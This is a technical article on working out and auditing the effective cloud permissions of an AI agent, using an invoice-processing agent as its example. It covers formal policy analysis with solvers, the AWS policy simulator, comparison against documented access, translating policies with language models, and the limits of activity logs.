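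The wildcards make the general problem PSPACE-complete, so no known method solves it quickly for every input. Real policies are much easier than the worst case. Backes and colleagues report that Zelkova answered 99% of questions about them in under 160 milliseconds. The same translation lets an engineer test whether one policy allows anything that another does not.

### Modelling many policies at once

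Zelkova evaluates one policy at a time, so on its own it cannot tell case B from case C. Barnett and colleagues built IAM-MultiPolicyAnalyzer to add the rules for combining policies. They wrote these rules in a small language made for the purpose, in which each line corresponds to a line of the real authorisation engine. Whenever the engine would evaluate a policy, the model inserts Zelkova's formula for it, with the appropriate principal filled in. Leaving explicit denials aside, case C becomes

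$$\varphi_I(\text{Ace}, a, r) \land \bigl( \varphi_R(\text{Ace}, a, r) \lor \varphi_R(\text{111}, a, r) \bigr)$$

where $\varphi_I$ is the formula for Ace's policy and $\varphi_R$ the formula for the bucket policy. The variables $a$ and $r$ must have the same values throughout. Otherwise the solver could combine a permission to read one file with a permission to delete another and report access that nobody has.

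AWS's engineers wrote the engine for speed, and it handles about a billion authorisations a second, so translating its code directly would give the solver very hard formulas. If a model were based on AWS's documentation instead, nobody could test it properly against the engine, because the documentation is too far from the code.

Barnett and colleagues tested the model by comparing it with the engine and with a program they had written from the published documentation. They generated about 1,500 cases covering the combinations of policy types and, within each, the combinations of allow, implicit deny and explicit deny. The model matched the engine in every case. The program based on the documentation gave the wrong result in two edge cases, and AWS has since corrected the documentation. Before the correction, anyone who worked out permissions by hand could have got these cases wrong even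 if they followed the documentation exactly. One of the cases involves NotPrincipal, an element that applies a statement to every principal except those listed. AWS now warns customers not to use it in a deny statement for users or roles that have a permissions boundary.

The full agreement is good evidence that the model combines policies correctly, but weaker evidence that it interprets a single policy correctly, because the tests did not vary the wording. For interpreting single policies, Barnett and colleagues relied on Zelkova, which AWS had used in production for more than seven years. Outsiders can't repeat the comparison because the engine's code is closed.

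The tool is fast enough for routine checks. In a random sample of a million requests, the median response took 182 milliseconds, and 99% took no more than 349. AWS was running about two million requests a week. An internal security team had previously combined Zelkova's formulas with its own hand-written rules. On 3,819 of that team's requests, the new tool gave the same answers and took about a tenth of a second longer on average. The team switched because the speed was similar and the comparison with the engine gave it assurance that the results were right. After switching, the team could extend its checks to resource-based policies.

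The service can determine whether a given principal has any kind of access to a given bucket under all the associated policies. For the invoice role and the payroll bucket, the solver would return a request to read a payroll file, even if the engineer hadn't suspected that action beforehand. The answer depends on having every relevant policy, because the solver can't account for a bucket policy that nobody supplied. In 2025 the service was internal to AWS, which was building tools on it for customers.

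### Simulators and live queries

AWS customers can also use a policy simulator, which evaluates a named action on a named resource without sending a real request. Before AWS updated it on 30 July 2026, the simulator gave wrong results for service control policies with conditions, such as a rule that blocks requests outside one region (Akaike, 2026, *IAM Policy Simulator has migrated to the IAM console with added features*). It can now evaluate these policies, and engineers can also test a proposed set of service control policies before applying it.

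Another addition lets a program exclude chosen policies and see what changes, as people could already do in the console. Classmethod's *I Tried Out "PolicyExclusionList," a New Feature of IAM Policy Simulator* (2026) tests this on a user with permission to read files, an explicit deny and a boundary that didn't include reading. Excluding the explicit deny changed the result to an implicit deny, and the simulator allowed the request once the tester excluded the boundary too. The invoice engineer can use the same method on the mail problem by excluding the service control policies. If the simulator then allows mail, the organisation-level deny is the only thing blocking it among the policies the simulator evaluates.

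AWS's *IAM policy testing with the IAM policy simulator* says the simulator does not support resource control policies. It also says that results can differ from live behaviour for policies on private network endpoints, resources with several policies, and role chaining, where a program uses one role to assume another. AWS recommends checking the results against the live environment.

The gap that affects the invoice agent is that the simulator does not support resource-based policies for roles, according to AWS's *How to simulate policies*. If the engineer tests all six permissions in the agent's table, with the service control policies included, the simulator gets five right. It reports that the role can read invoices, write to the ledger, delete invoices and read exchange rates, and that it cannot send mail. But it wrongly reports that the role cannot access payroll, because no identity-based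 policy grants that access, so the engineer would miss the agent's most sensitive permission.

Calling the simulator from a program might avoid this problem. In Akaike's trial, the simulator evaluated a bucket policy for a role in another account, despite AWS's statement, after he supplied the policy by hand. AWS's *simulate-principal-policy*, the reference page for the command he used, states that the simulator does not retrieve resources' policies automatically. The engineer would therefore have to find the payroll bucket policy first, and could then simply read it. It is more reliable to collect every resource-based policy in the account and search them for the role, its sessions, the account itself and wildcards.

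The simulator can also overstate access. Akaike found that the simulator's console treats a bucket in another account as if it were in the same account, so it may report success when the other account's policy would block the request.

Conditions cause errors in the opposite direction. The simulator fills in some facts about the principal, but the engineer has to supply other values, such as the network address. If a value is missing, the simulator returns an implicit deny. An engineer who forgets to supply the address when testing the sample invoice statement will see a denial for something the agent does every working day. The command lists the missing values, except for those that appear only in service control policies, which AWS withholds for security reasons.

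A live query checks permissions against the real service instead of a model or simulator. On Google Cloud, most resources have a testIamPermissions method. A program sends it a list of permissions, and it returns those that the caller has on that resource. Google Cloud's *Test permissions for custom user interfaces* describes the method as a way to decide which buttons and pages to show a user. The method tests only the caller's permissions, so the engineer has to run it with the agent's credentials. The list cannot contain wildcards, so the engineer also has to name every permission.

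It is also unreliable as a security check. In its reference for one service, Google Cloud warns that the method is not for authorisation checking and may "fail open" without warning, which normally means that a fault causes it to report a permission as granted. If the resource doesn't exist, the method returns an empty list instead of an error, so a misspelt bucket name would give the same result as a bucket the agent cannot use.

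Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines, has a command called "auth can-i". According to Kubernetes' *kubectl auth*, the command tests whether an identity can perform a single action, and an engineer with permission to impersonate a service account can test that account without having its credentials. The command can also list the actions an identity may perform in one namespace, which is a named section of a cluster. That is closer to a full enumeration than Google's method, but Red Hat's *Chapter 12. SelfSubjectRulesReview [authorization.k8s.io/v1]*, which documents the underlying query, warns that the list may be incomplete, depending on how the server authorises requests and whether errors occur during the evaluation.

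| | Formal analysis | AWS simulator | Live queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| What answers | A model of the engine | A simulation | The service itself |
| Form of the question | Any request that fits a description | Named actions on named resources | Named permissions on one resource, or a list for one Kubernetes namespace |
| Can it rule out access? | Yes, if the engineer supplies every relevant policy | Only for the combinations tested | Only for the combinations tested, and not always reliably |
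| Gap most likely to matter for an agent | Policies missing from the input | Resource-based policies for roles | Permissions nobody thought to test |

Formal analysis is the best way to list an agent's permissions because it can reveal access that nobody thought to test. The list may include permissions that the agent can use only in circumstances that never occur, such as from a network address it never has. For a security check, listing too many permissions is better than missing some. Simulators and live queries are still useful for confirming individual results.

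### Roles the agent can assume or hand on

The formula for $E$ covers requests the agent makes as its own role, but the agent may also be able to assume another role if that role's trust policy allows it. If the trust policy names the whole account instead of the agent's role, the agent's own policy must also allow it to assume the other role, much as in case C. The engineer follows the chain of roles, as in the inventory, and adds each role's effective permissions.

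The simulator is a poor tool for this search. AWS says it does not support resource-based policies, which include trust policies, for roles. The command also does not accept an already assumed role as the simulated caller. Barnett and colleagues' model does cover multi-step delegation chains.

An agent can also act through a role without assuming it. Many cloud services run programs for their customers, and whoever sets up a program chooses the role it runs under. In AWS, this requires the iam:PassRole permission. Suppose finance-dev also allowed the invoice agent to create small cloud programs and give them an administrator role. The agent could then write a program that deletes the ledger and have AWS run it. Deleting the ledger would not appear in any policy on the agent's role, and the log would record the deletion under the administrator role.

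The engineer has to look for agents that have both iam:PassRole and permission to create programs, since neither looks alarming alone, and add the permissions of every role that such an agent could pass. An agent may also get another agent to act for it by sending it a message, and no IAM policy records this influence.

The invoice role can neither assume another role nor hand one on, so its total remains at five permissions.

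### What an agent could come to do

Some permissions let their holder change IAM policies. An agent that can attach policies to its own role could grant itself payroll access in one request and use it in the next. The engineer would want to know which permissions such an agent could ever obtain, as well as those it has now.

A theorem in *Protection in Operating Systems* (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) limits what anyone can say about what an identity can do. The paper represents a protection system as a table with a row for each subject, such as a running program, and a column for each object, such as a file. Each cell contains the subject's rights to the object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks whether certain rights are present and, if they are, adds or removes rights, subjects or objects in a short series of steps. For instance, one command might let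 the owner of a file give another subject the right to read it.

A right leaks if a command puts it in a cell where it was not before. Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can decide, for every such system and starting table, whether some sequence of commands will leak a given right. The commands contain no loops, but people can run them in any order and as often as they like, and the table can grow without limit. For any computer program, someone can therefore build a protection system that imitates it and leaks a right exactly when the program finishes. An algorithm that could always predict the leak could also predict whether any program will finish, which Alan Turing had shown to be impossible.

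Tripunitara and Li (2006), in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found errors in two other arguments in the 1976 paper, but the main theorem stands. They also proved the theorem for more specific questions, including whether a particular subject can ever gain a particular right to a particular object. A company would ask this kind of question about its agent and the payroll files.

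The theorem concerns what happens after any number of changes, so it does not affect the calculation of $E$, which describes the current state. Tripunitara and Li point out that checking whether a subject has a right in the current state is easy, because it only requires looking in the table. A cloud provider has no such table, so the engineer has to derive each entry from policies. But at any moment there are finitely many policies, and their language has no loops, so the question becomes one formula that a solver can in principle always settle.

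Even there, the result rules out only a method that works for every system. Harrison and colleagues compare this to grammars for programming languages. No algorithm can determine for every grammar whether it is ambiguous, yet people have proved that particular grammars are unambiguous. Harrison and colleagues also gave an algorithm for protection systems in which each command performs a single step, though they admitted that such systems are "not terribly realistic".

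A company can often avoid the hard question of what permissions an agent could give itself by setting a limit that the agent cannot change. Suppose an organisation-level policy explicitly denies an agent's account all access to payroll, and no role available to the agent can edit that policy or act from another account. AWS will then refuse the agent's requests for payroll files, whatever permissions the agent grants its own role. Without such a limit, the engineer should assume that an agent with permission to edit policies can obtain any permission in the account.

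The invoice agent's role has no permission to change policies, so its five permissions will stay the same until somebody else changes them.

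## Comparing effective permissions with the policy document

The engineer now has the invoice role's five effective permissions (E) and the access record that the head of finance signed (D). Anyone can compare lists this short by eye. Real policies can run to hundreds of lines of patterns and exceptions, and comparing them line by line, as programmers compare two versions of a file, can be misleading.

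### Why comparing the text fails

Two policies can be worded quite differently and still allow the same requests. Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026), in *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, asked 41 software engineers and graduate students to compare two versions of an AWS policy and list what had changed. Both versions allowed the same requests, but only 18 participants correctly answered that the new version added no access, and only 16 that it removed none.

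Policies that look almost identical can also allow very different requests. These two resource patterns differ by one slash:

```
arn:aws:s3:::supplier-invoices/*
arn:aws:s3:::supplier-invoices*
```

Removing the slash expands the pattern from the files in one bucket to include every file in any other bucket whose name starts the same way, such as supplier-invoices-disputes.

It can even be hard to tell whether an edit expands or restricts an agent's permissions. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of an agent that may discount orders of 50 items or more unless they include limited-edition products. Somebody edits the exception so that it applies only to orders of more than 200 items. This narrows the exception and so expands the agent's permissions, even though adding a condition looks like a restriction. The agent can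 now discount an order of 73 limited-edition items, which the old policy would have blocked.

### Two queries for a solver

A semantic comparison ignores the wording and compares the sets of requests that two policies allow. Let $\varphi_E$ be a formula that is true for exactly the requests in E, which the engineer gets by combining all the policies that apply to the role, and let $\varphi_D$ be the same for D. The engineer asks an SMT solver whether any request $x$ satisfies

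$$\varphi_E(x) \land \lnot \varphi_D(x)$$

Let E be the set of requests that the agent's effective permissions allow, and D the set that the policy document allows, encoded as the formulas $\varphi_E$ and $\varphi_D$. The engineer uses a solver to check whether any request $x$ satisfies $\varphi_E(x) \land \lnot \varphi_D(x)$. If one does, the solver returns it as an example of undocumented access. If none does, E lies within D. The engineer then runs the reverse query, $\varphi_D(x) \land \lnot \varphi_E(x)$, to look for documented permissions that do not work. *Synthesizing Access Control Policies using Large Language Models* (Vatsa, Patel and Eiers, 2025) sets out the four possible results.

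| Is anything in E but not D? | Is anything in D but not E? | Relation | What it means for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | Equivalent | The role matches the document |
| yes | no | E is more permissive | The agent has undocumented access |
| no | yes | E is less permissive | A documented permission does not work |
| yes | yes | Incomparable | Both problems are present |

For the invoice agent, the solver might return a request by the role for s3:GetObject on payroll/2026-11/salaries.csv. An auditor can check this request against the policies or try it on a test copy. The head of finance, who has never read a policy file, can tell that the agent should not have this access.

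One example is not a complete list, though. If the engineer excludes that one file and asks again, the solver can simply return another payroll file, so the engineer has to exclude the whole class:

$$\varphi_E(x) \land \lnot \varphi_D(x) \land \lnot \bigl( a = \text{s3:GetObject} \land r \text{ begins with “payroll/”} \bigr)$$

The class should be no wider than the finding. Excluding everything in the payroll bucket would also hide a permission to overwrite the files.

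The solver next returns a request to delete an invoice, then one to read the exchange rates, and then finds no others. The reverse query returns a request to send mail and then no others. After six queries, the engineer knows that E and D are incomparable, because three permissions are undocumented and one documented permission does not work.

### AWS's policy checks

AWS customers can run a version of this comparison with the *CheckNoNewAccess* command in IAM Access Analyzer. The command's AWS reference page lists three inputs: an existing policy, a new policy, and whether they are identity or resource policies. The engineer submits the documented policy as the existing one and the policy in force as the new one. PASS means the policy in force allows nothing beyond the documented policy, and FAIL means it might. After a failure, the response identifies a statement in the policy but does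 not include an example request.

According to AWS's *Checks for validating policies*, the check uses Zelkova, which translates policies into formulas. In rare cases it cannot determine whether a statement grants new access and fails the policy to be safe, so a failure is occasionally a false alarm. A pass is strong evidence that the policy grants no new access. If several statements are at fault, the response lists only one, so the engineer has to fix it and run the check again.

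The check also covers conditions, which a comparison of action lists would miss. AWS's *Introducing IAM Access Analyzer custom policy checks* describes a policy that lets users start and stop only the virtual machines tagged with their own names. The check fails a new version that allows the same two actions without the tag condition.

The main limitation is that each side of the comparison is a single document. For the invoice role, the engineer has to run several checks:

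| Policy in force | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| invoice-agent | The access record, written as a policy | PASS |
| finance-dev | The access record, written as a policy | FAIL, because it allows deleting invoices and reading exchange rates |
| Payroll bucket policy | A bucket policy that lists only the approved readers | FAIL, because it also allows the invoice role |

Together these checks find all three undocumented permissions, provided the engineer remembers to submit the bucket policy. They do not find the mail problem, even if the engineer swaps the inputs to run the reverse query. That check passes because invoice-agent allows mail and the command has no input for the organisation-level policy that blocks it. The analysis also uses only the text of the policies, so it cannot look up, for example, whether an account belongs to a certain organisation.

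To find out whether a role has permissions beyond its documented policy, the engineer has to use that document as the reference policy. AWS says reference policies typically allow broad access in one statement and deny the problematic permissions in another. Passing a check against that kind of reference shows only that the role's policy doesn't grant the denied permissions.

A company with no formal document can use a related check, which tests that a policy does not grant certain actions, access to certain resources, or a combination of the two. In AWS's example, the check fails a policy that would let its holder switch off the audit log. It is less useful for the payroll bucket because the list of forbidden access cannot specify principals, so a bucket policy that allowed only the payroll staff would still fail.

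Some teams keep a list of requests with the result they expect for each and run it through AWS's policy simulator. Scott Logic, a software consultancy, describes doing this in 2025. Because the simulator does not evaluate bucket policies for roles, the firm's engineer submits the role's policies under the name of a made-up user and supplies the role's real name as a condition value. This works with an unedited bucket policy only if the policy identifies roles by condition. The payroll bucket policy names the invoice role as its principal, so the engineer would have to edit a copy of the policy first. A list like this catches changes to known permissions well, but nobody would have put payroll on the invoice agent's list without already suspecting that the agent had access to it.

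### Cedar Analysis

An agent may also have a second policy that covers its tool calls. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026) describes a feature that lets companies route an agent's tool calls through a gateway, which checks each call against policies written in Cedar, AWS's open-source policy language. IAM still controls what the tool can do in the cloud once the gateway allows a call, so a company with such a gateway has to check both the Cedar policies and the IAM policy.

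AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* presents a tool that compares two sets of Cedar policies and reports one of the four relations for each action. Its example is a photo-sharing service where users may view their own photos and any public image file. A developer splits this policy into three simpler ones: owners may view their photos, anybody may view image files, and nobody may view private files. The tool reports that the new policies are less permissive, because the ban on private files now applies to their owners too.

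How far to trust such a result depends on whether the comparison is sound and complete. Soundness means that a report of no differing requests is always correct, and completeness means that a report of a differing request is always correct. An engineer could miss access if the comparison is unsound, and would waste time on false alarms if it is incomplete.

According to *SymCert* (Torlak, 2026), Zelkova's translation is sound but not complete, which is consistent with the false alarms that AWS describes. For Cedar, Torlak proved that five analyses, including the equivalence test, are both sound and complete. She wrote the proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The proofs assume that the solver is correct, and they apply to the Lean version of the analyses. AWS runs a Rust version and compares the two every day on random inputs.

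Completeness takes extra work because a solver can return an impossible situation. In Torlak's example, the solver finds a request to take a computer science course, but its answer includes a course category that contains itself, which Cedar's data rules forbid. SymCert keeps the parts of the answer that the policy depends on and removes impossible relations from the rest. An engineer can then run the resulting request and its surrounding data through Cedar itself.

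### Turning a policy into short statements

Solver queries need a formal D. If the document is written in prose, an engineer can instead turn the enforced policy into statements short enough to compare with the document. Access Analyzer has done this for resource policies since its launch in December 2019, using stratified abstraction, a method Backes, Berrueco and colleagues describe in *Stratified Abstraction of Access Control Policies*.

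The example policy has three statements, which allow requests from networks A and B, allow requests from organisation 2, and deny requests from network B unless they come from organisation 1. The method collects the values in the policy and starts with the broadest finding, "any network, any organisation". It then uses Zelkova to check whether the policy allows any request that this finding covers but no narrower finding does. The policy allows no request that comes from both an unlisted network and an unlisted organisation, so the method discards the broad finding and tries four narrower ones.

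| Candidate finding | Does the policy allow anything that only this finding covers? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Network A, any organisation | yes | Keep |
| Organisation 2, any network | yes | Keep |
| Network B, any organisation | no | Narrow further |
| Organisation 1, any network | no | Narrow further |
| Network B and organisation 1 | yes | Keep |

The policy becomes three positive statements, with no exceptions to work out. Testing every combination separately would have taken nine queries and produced five statements. Backes and colleagues also tried the method on 165 of the more complex policies in a random sample from AWS. For 64% of them, it produced at most a fifth of the possible findings.

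The findings cover everything the policy allows, so a reviewer who accepts every finding can accept the whole policy. They may also cover a little more than the policy allows. For example, "Organisation 2, any network" includes requests from network B, which the policy denies. A reviewer can therefore rely on the findings to detect undocumented access, but not to confirm that a documented permission works.

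One of the statements would be that the invoice role can read files in the payroll bucket. The engineer can see, without translating the access record into a formula, that nothing in it matches this statement.

### Wildcards and permissions that do not exist yet

A pattern also grants access to things that did not exist when somebody approved it. Microsoft advises against wildcards in custom roles because they will also grant actions that it adds later. The same applies to resources. *Permissions on the Loose* describes a tool that writes patterns covering a whole folder so that the policy will still work for files created later. The invoice agent needs this to read tomorrow's invoices, but if a colleague saves a list of suppliers' bank details in the same bucket, the agent can read that too.

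A semantic comparison does not catch this growth. If D and E contain the same pattern, both queries return nothing, even if the pattern now covers more actions. To detect the change, the engineer has to expand the pattern into the actions that currently match it, store that list with the approval, and compare it with a new expansion later.

Parisel (2025), in *Quantifying Azure RBAC Wildcard Overreach*, built a tool that does the expansion for Azure, Microsoft's cloud. Given every action of one service, minus reads and deletions, it returns the five actions that remain. He then used it to measure how far wildcards can reach. Azure's action names form a tree, with "Microsoft" near the top, then the service, then the type of resource and finally a verb such as "read". For the set $P$ of actions that a pattern matches, Parisel defines

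$$\text{Diam}(P) = \min_{u \neq v \in P} \text{depth}\bigl(\text{LCA}(u, v)\bigr)$$

where $\text{LCA}(u, v)$ is the lowest point in the tree that the names of actions $u$ and $v$ share. A low score means a wide reach. A score of 1 means that the pattern matches actions in different services, and a score of 2 that it stays within one service but covers unrelated parts of it.

For each of Azure's 15,481 actions, Parisel generated 40 patterns by replacing a random part of the name with an asterisk, and ruled out obviously broad ones such as "Microsoft.\*". In each of ten rounds, a program then altered the patterns and kept the half with the widest reach. About half of the actions ended up with a pattern that spanned several services, and nearly all the rest had a score of 2. Fewer than 3% scored 3 or more. One pattern, "Microsoft.Aut\*s/delete", matches the actions for deleting administrators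 and for deleting certificates in an unrelated automation service.

The program searched for the worst case, so these figures show how far a badly placed wildcard can reach, not how often people write one. Microsoft's built-in roles do not put wildcards in the middle of a name, though customers can. The score also does not measure harm, so a pattern that covers two harmless reads in different services scores worse than one that covers every deletion in a single database service.

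### Policies written in prose

According to its record, the invoice agent may "read invoices". To run the two queries, the engineer has to translate those words into actions and resources. They might include the archive of paid invoices, earlier versions of a file, or the invoices the company sends to its own customers. Choosing s3:GetObject on supplier-invoices/\* resolves the ambiguity, but a solver cannot check whether the head of finance would agree with that choice. "Send mail" is even vaguer, because taken literally it lets the agent write to anybody, although the head of finance probably meant only suppliers.

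AWS's *Writing policies in natural language* recommends that each rule state who may do what and under which conditions. It rejects phrases such as "when the amount is reasonable", as well as "A or B and C", which has two meanings. Even a precisely worded request can depend on facts it leaves out. *Natural Language Access Control (NLAC)* (2026) gives the example of somebody asking for access to the "robot arm", where the translator has to know which service controls the arm.

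Language models can do the translation, with mixed results. In a study combining language models with exact logical methods, Vatsa and colleagues had models explain 587 AWS policies in English, then rebuild each policy from its explanation alone. Most of the policies were variations on 41 originals. A solver then checked whether the two versions of each policy were equivalent. The best model succeeded for 94% of policies. The weakest reasoning model succeeded for 36%, even though its explanations were fluent and consistent. Reasoning models also had to predict whether a policy would allow particular requests. Half of the requests were allowed, so guessing would be right 50% of the time, and the models were right 59% to 68% of the time.

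Newer models may well do better, but Vatsa and colleagues also make an argument that applies to any model. They argue that ordinary software can translate a complete and unambiguous specification without a language model, while an ambiguous specification leaves nothing to check the translation against. The first claim is a little too strong, since a manager who writes precise English may still want help with JSON. The second claim holds for "read invoices" however good the model is.

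In *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026) split each rule into parts such as subject, action and condition before generating code. This method produced correct code for 50.3% of 372 rules, compared with 15.3% for a single prompt. Typical errors with the single prompt included leaving out conditions and giving every nurse the access meant for "the assigned nurse".

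*Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (Habib, Zhang and Haider, 2026) reports that 95.7% of 714 sentences were translated faithfully into formal rules. This rate is not comparable with Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy's, because they required working code that passed tests. Habib and colleagues' system turns each rule back into English and uses a model to check whether the original sentence supports it. This check sent 10.5% of sentences to a person and caught 26 of the 31 errors. Checks on a policy's form are much weaker, and in an earlier system by the same group they caught only 9.2% of the errors of meaning that the researchers had planted.

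AgentCore's policy-writing feature has a similar limit. A language model drafts the Cedar policy, and Cedar Analysis checks it for logical faults, such as rules that allow everything or can never apply. This check would not catch a draft that allowed refunds up to $5,000 instead of the intended $500.

The person who approved the prose therefore has to confirm the translation, and the solver can find cases to ask them about. The engineer writes down two plausible readings of "read invoices" and asks the solver for a request that only one of them allows. The solver might return a request to read a paid invoice from 2019. The head of finance can say whether that request should be allowed, and her answer becomes part of D.

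Translating a formal policy into something readable is safer, because an exact answer exists to check the model against. Vatsa and colleagues' tool, PolicySummarizer, first computes an exact description of the resources a policy allows, or of the difference between two policies. In one case this ran to more than 4,000 characters. A language model shortens it, and the tool calculates the overlap

$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

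where $A$ is the set of resource names that match the exact description and $B$ the set that match the short one. If $J$ is below a threshold that the user chooses, the tool discards the short version and shows the exact one. For 497 of 546 AWS policies, $J$ was 1. For 27, the descriptions had almost nothing in common. Vatsa and colleagues recommend a threshold of 1 for important reviews. Even then, the match holds only for names up to the length that the tool counts, which was 100 characters for AWS.

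With these summaries, 38 of the 41 participants correctly answered that the new policy removed no access, up from 16. They had already seen the same policies as raw JSON, so some of the improvement may come from practice. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have brought the number to about 28.

### Ranking the findings

Comparing a real role with its policy document may produce dozens of findings, so the engineer has to prioritize them. Access to sensitive data, such as salaries, comes first, partly because a leak can't be reversed the way a deleted file can be restored from a backup. After that, permission to change something matters more than permission to read it, and changes that nobody can undo matter more than those with a backup.

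Permissions that can be used to gain other permissions also belong at the top. Datadog's *Role definition allows custom role creation* warns that a single Azure action, roleDefinitions/write, lets its holder create or change roles and so gain more access. AWS's sample reference policy likewise forbids passing sensitive roles to a service.

A raw count of findings hides these differences. A role with 40 undocumented permissions to read public documents is less dangerous than a role with one undocumented permission to edit policies. The count also depends on whether the engineer counts policy lines or actions, since "Microsoft.Compute/\*" is one line but covers many actions. Counting possible requests is no better, because permission to read a bucket covers every possible file name, even if the bucket holds only twelve files. An engineer trying to lower the count will also be tempted to start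 with the easy findings, which are often harmless.

For the invoice agent, the ranking is as follows.

| Rank | Finding | Reason | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Can read payroll, undocumented | Sensitive data, and a leak is permanent | Remove the role from the bucket policy |
| 2 | Can delete invoices, undocumented | A change, and permanent unless the bucket keeps old versions | Remove the permission from finance-dev |
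| 3 | Can read exchange rates, undocumented | Read-only, and the data is not sensitive | Leave it until a trial run shows whether the agent needs it |
| 4 | Cannot send mail, though documented | No excess access, but suppliers get no replies | Ask for an exception to the organisation-level policy once payroll access is gone |

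## What activity logs and field studies show about unused permissions

The invoice agent can read exchange rates without anybody's approval, and neither its role nor the access record shows whether it needs to. The engineer would naturally check the logs next, because a permission that the agent never uses is an obvious candidate for removal. The permissions used in the logs form the set U, and "unused access" in cloud tools is roughly E − U.

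### How AWS reports usage

The simplest source is AWS's last-accessed record, which gives the date and time of the latest attempt to use each service that a role's own policies allow. It goes back at least 400 days. For some services, it also dates individual management actions, such as creating or deleting a bucket, but not data events, such as reading a file in the bucket.

IAM Access Analyzer reports roles with no activity, unused passwords and access keys, and unused permissions, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer findings*. For individual actions, it covers only those that the last-accessed record supports. The customer chooses a tracking period of 1 to 365 days, and AWS charges for each role and user it analyses. AWS Security Hub includes a version that uses a fixed 90-day period and re-evaluates its findings every 24 hours, according to AWS's *Understanding unused access findings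 in Security Hub*.

The analyzer can also generate a policy template from a role's activity. It reads up to 90 days of CloudTrail events and includes the actions the role used, according to AWS's *IAM Access Analyzer policy generation*. Where it can identify only the service, the engineer has to add the actions by hand.

### What the logs leave out

Most of the invoice agent's work consists of data events, which CloudTrail does not record by default. Even with that logging turned on, policy generation does not identify individual data actions. A policy generated for the invoice agent would show that the role uses storage, but the engineer would have to pick "read" or "delete" from a menu. AWS advises customers to use CloudTrail itself for audits.

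CloudTrail and the last-accessed record don't track iam:PassRole, the permission to hand a role to a program, so an engineer can't use them to show that an agent no longer needs it. This permission is one of the most dangerous an agent can hold. Generated policies also omit it, so an agent that needs it will fail once the generated policy replaces the old one.

Some actions have one name in the log and another in the policy. For example, a program can list the files in a bucket with a request called ListObjects, but the permission it needs is s3:ListBucket. An engineer who searches the log for the permission's name will find nothing, and may remove a permission the agent uses every day.

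Usage records can also overstate what an agent has used. The service dates in the last-accessed record include attempts that IAM denied, and policy generation also reads denied events. If the invoice agent tries to email a supplier and the organisation-level policy blocks the message, the last-accessed record still shows the mail service as recently used, and only the CloudTrail entry shows that the attempt failed.

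CloudTrail's searchable event history covers 90 days, according to AWS. A company that wants a longer history must already have set up a trail, which saves events to a storage bucket. A longer tracking period in the analyzer delays findings about new permissions, because the analyzer evaluates only permissions that have existed for the whole period, as AWS's *Create an IAM Access Analyzer unused access analyzer* explains. With a 365-day period, an agent deployed in the spring would get no findings about its permissions until the following spring.

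A log window is most likely to miss rare tasks. Policy generation covers at most 90 days, two days less than the longest quarter, so a window from 1 July to 28 September contains no quarter-end. The usable window may be even shorter in a busy account, because AWS caps each run at 25 GB of log data, according to *IAM Access Analyzer quotas*. AWS also recommends choosing the shortest period possible to save time, which is poor advice for an agent with quarterly work.

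A task without a schedule can escape any window. If it comes up at random, on average once every $T$ days, the chance that a window of $W$ days misses it is

$$P(\text{miss}) = e^{-W/T}$$

For a task that comes up about four times a year, $T$ is 91. A 30-day window misses it 72% of the time, a 90-day window 37% and a full year 2%. If an agent has 20 such tasks, independent of one another, a year of logs will miss at least one of them about 31% of the time. Replaying the logs against a proposed policy has the same weakness, because tasks that didn't run in that period aren't in the logs.

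### The invoice agent's usage

Suppose the agent uses a database service only for the exchange-rate table. In late November, the engineer compares the last-accessed record with 30 days of CloudTrail logs, recorded with data events turned on.

| Permission | Last-accessed record | 30 days of CloudTrail |
|---|---|---|
| Read invoices | Storage, today | Used every working day |
| Delete invoices | Storage, today | No use |
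| Read payroll | Storage, today | No use |
| Write ledger | Ledger service, today | Used every working day |
| Read exchange rates | Database service, 30 September | No use |
| Send mail | Mail service, yesterday | Several attempts, all denied |

In the CloudTrail column, the permission that the agent needs at quarter-end looks exactly like the two it should lose. The last-accessed record can't separate the three storage permissions because it gives one date for all of them. It is more useful for the exchange rates because it goes back further and shows a date that is the last day of a quarter. An engineer who notices this can ask the accounts-payable manager what the agent was doing then.

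If the ledger were in the same database service, its daily entries would replace the September date. Even with that date, the engineer knows only that the agent tried to use the service, not that the task required it, so the engineer keeps the permission until a trial run shows whether the task needs it.

The denied messages also show that the agent is trying to do something the head of finance approved but the role does not allow. An engineer looking only for unused permissions would miss this.

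### Comparing requests with code

Parkinson and colleagues cite two figures for over-privilege in general. One vendor's analysis of several clouds found that identities used only 1% of their permissions, and another study found that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, which are automated jobs such as building and testing code, were over-privileged. The 1% figure shows that companies grant access broadly. It doesn't show how much access they could safely remove, because identities may need permissions they haven't used, and a single wildcard can add thousands of actions to the total.

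Outside researchers rarely have companies' logs, but they can study published software. Stowaway, a 2011 tool, compared the permissions that Android apps requested with those their code could use. *Beyond Maliciousness* (Pandey, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reviews this line of work, which later covered browser extensions and voice assistants. In each case, developers requested more permissions than they needed.

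Tool servers for agents follow the same pattern. Ma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *MAP*, started from 10,862 records of MCP servers in two public collections and found 272 repositories for servers that use SQL databases, of which they could retrieve 254. They compared the database privileges specified in each server's set-up instructions and configuration with the operations in its code. They sorted both into three levels: reading, writing and administration, which includes changing the database's structure. They counted a server as over-provisioned if its instructions specified a higher level than its code required.

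By this measure, 207 of the 254 (81.5%) requested too much access. Forty-seven explicitly requested full control of the database, although 31 of these only read and insert rows. One recommended a superuser account for a server that reads three tables of metadata. Separately, 46 repositories had database credentials written into their files.

The 81.5% could be too high or too low. It could be too high because some servers have a general query tool that runs SQL the agent writes as it works, so they may need more access than their code suggests. It could be too low because the three levels are coarse, so a server that reads one table with a login that covers every table counts as correctly provisioned. The study also measures the access specified in instructions, and a careful company can ignore them and create a narrower login.

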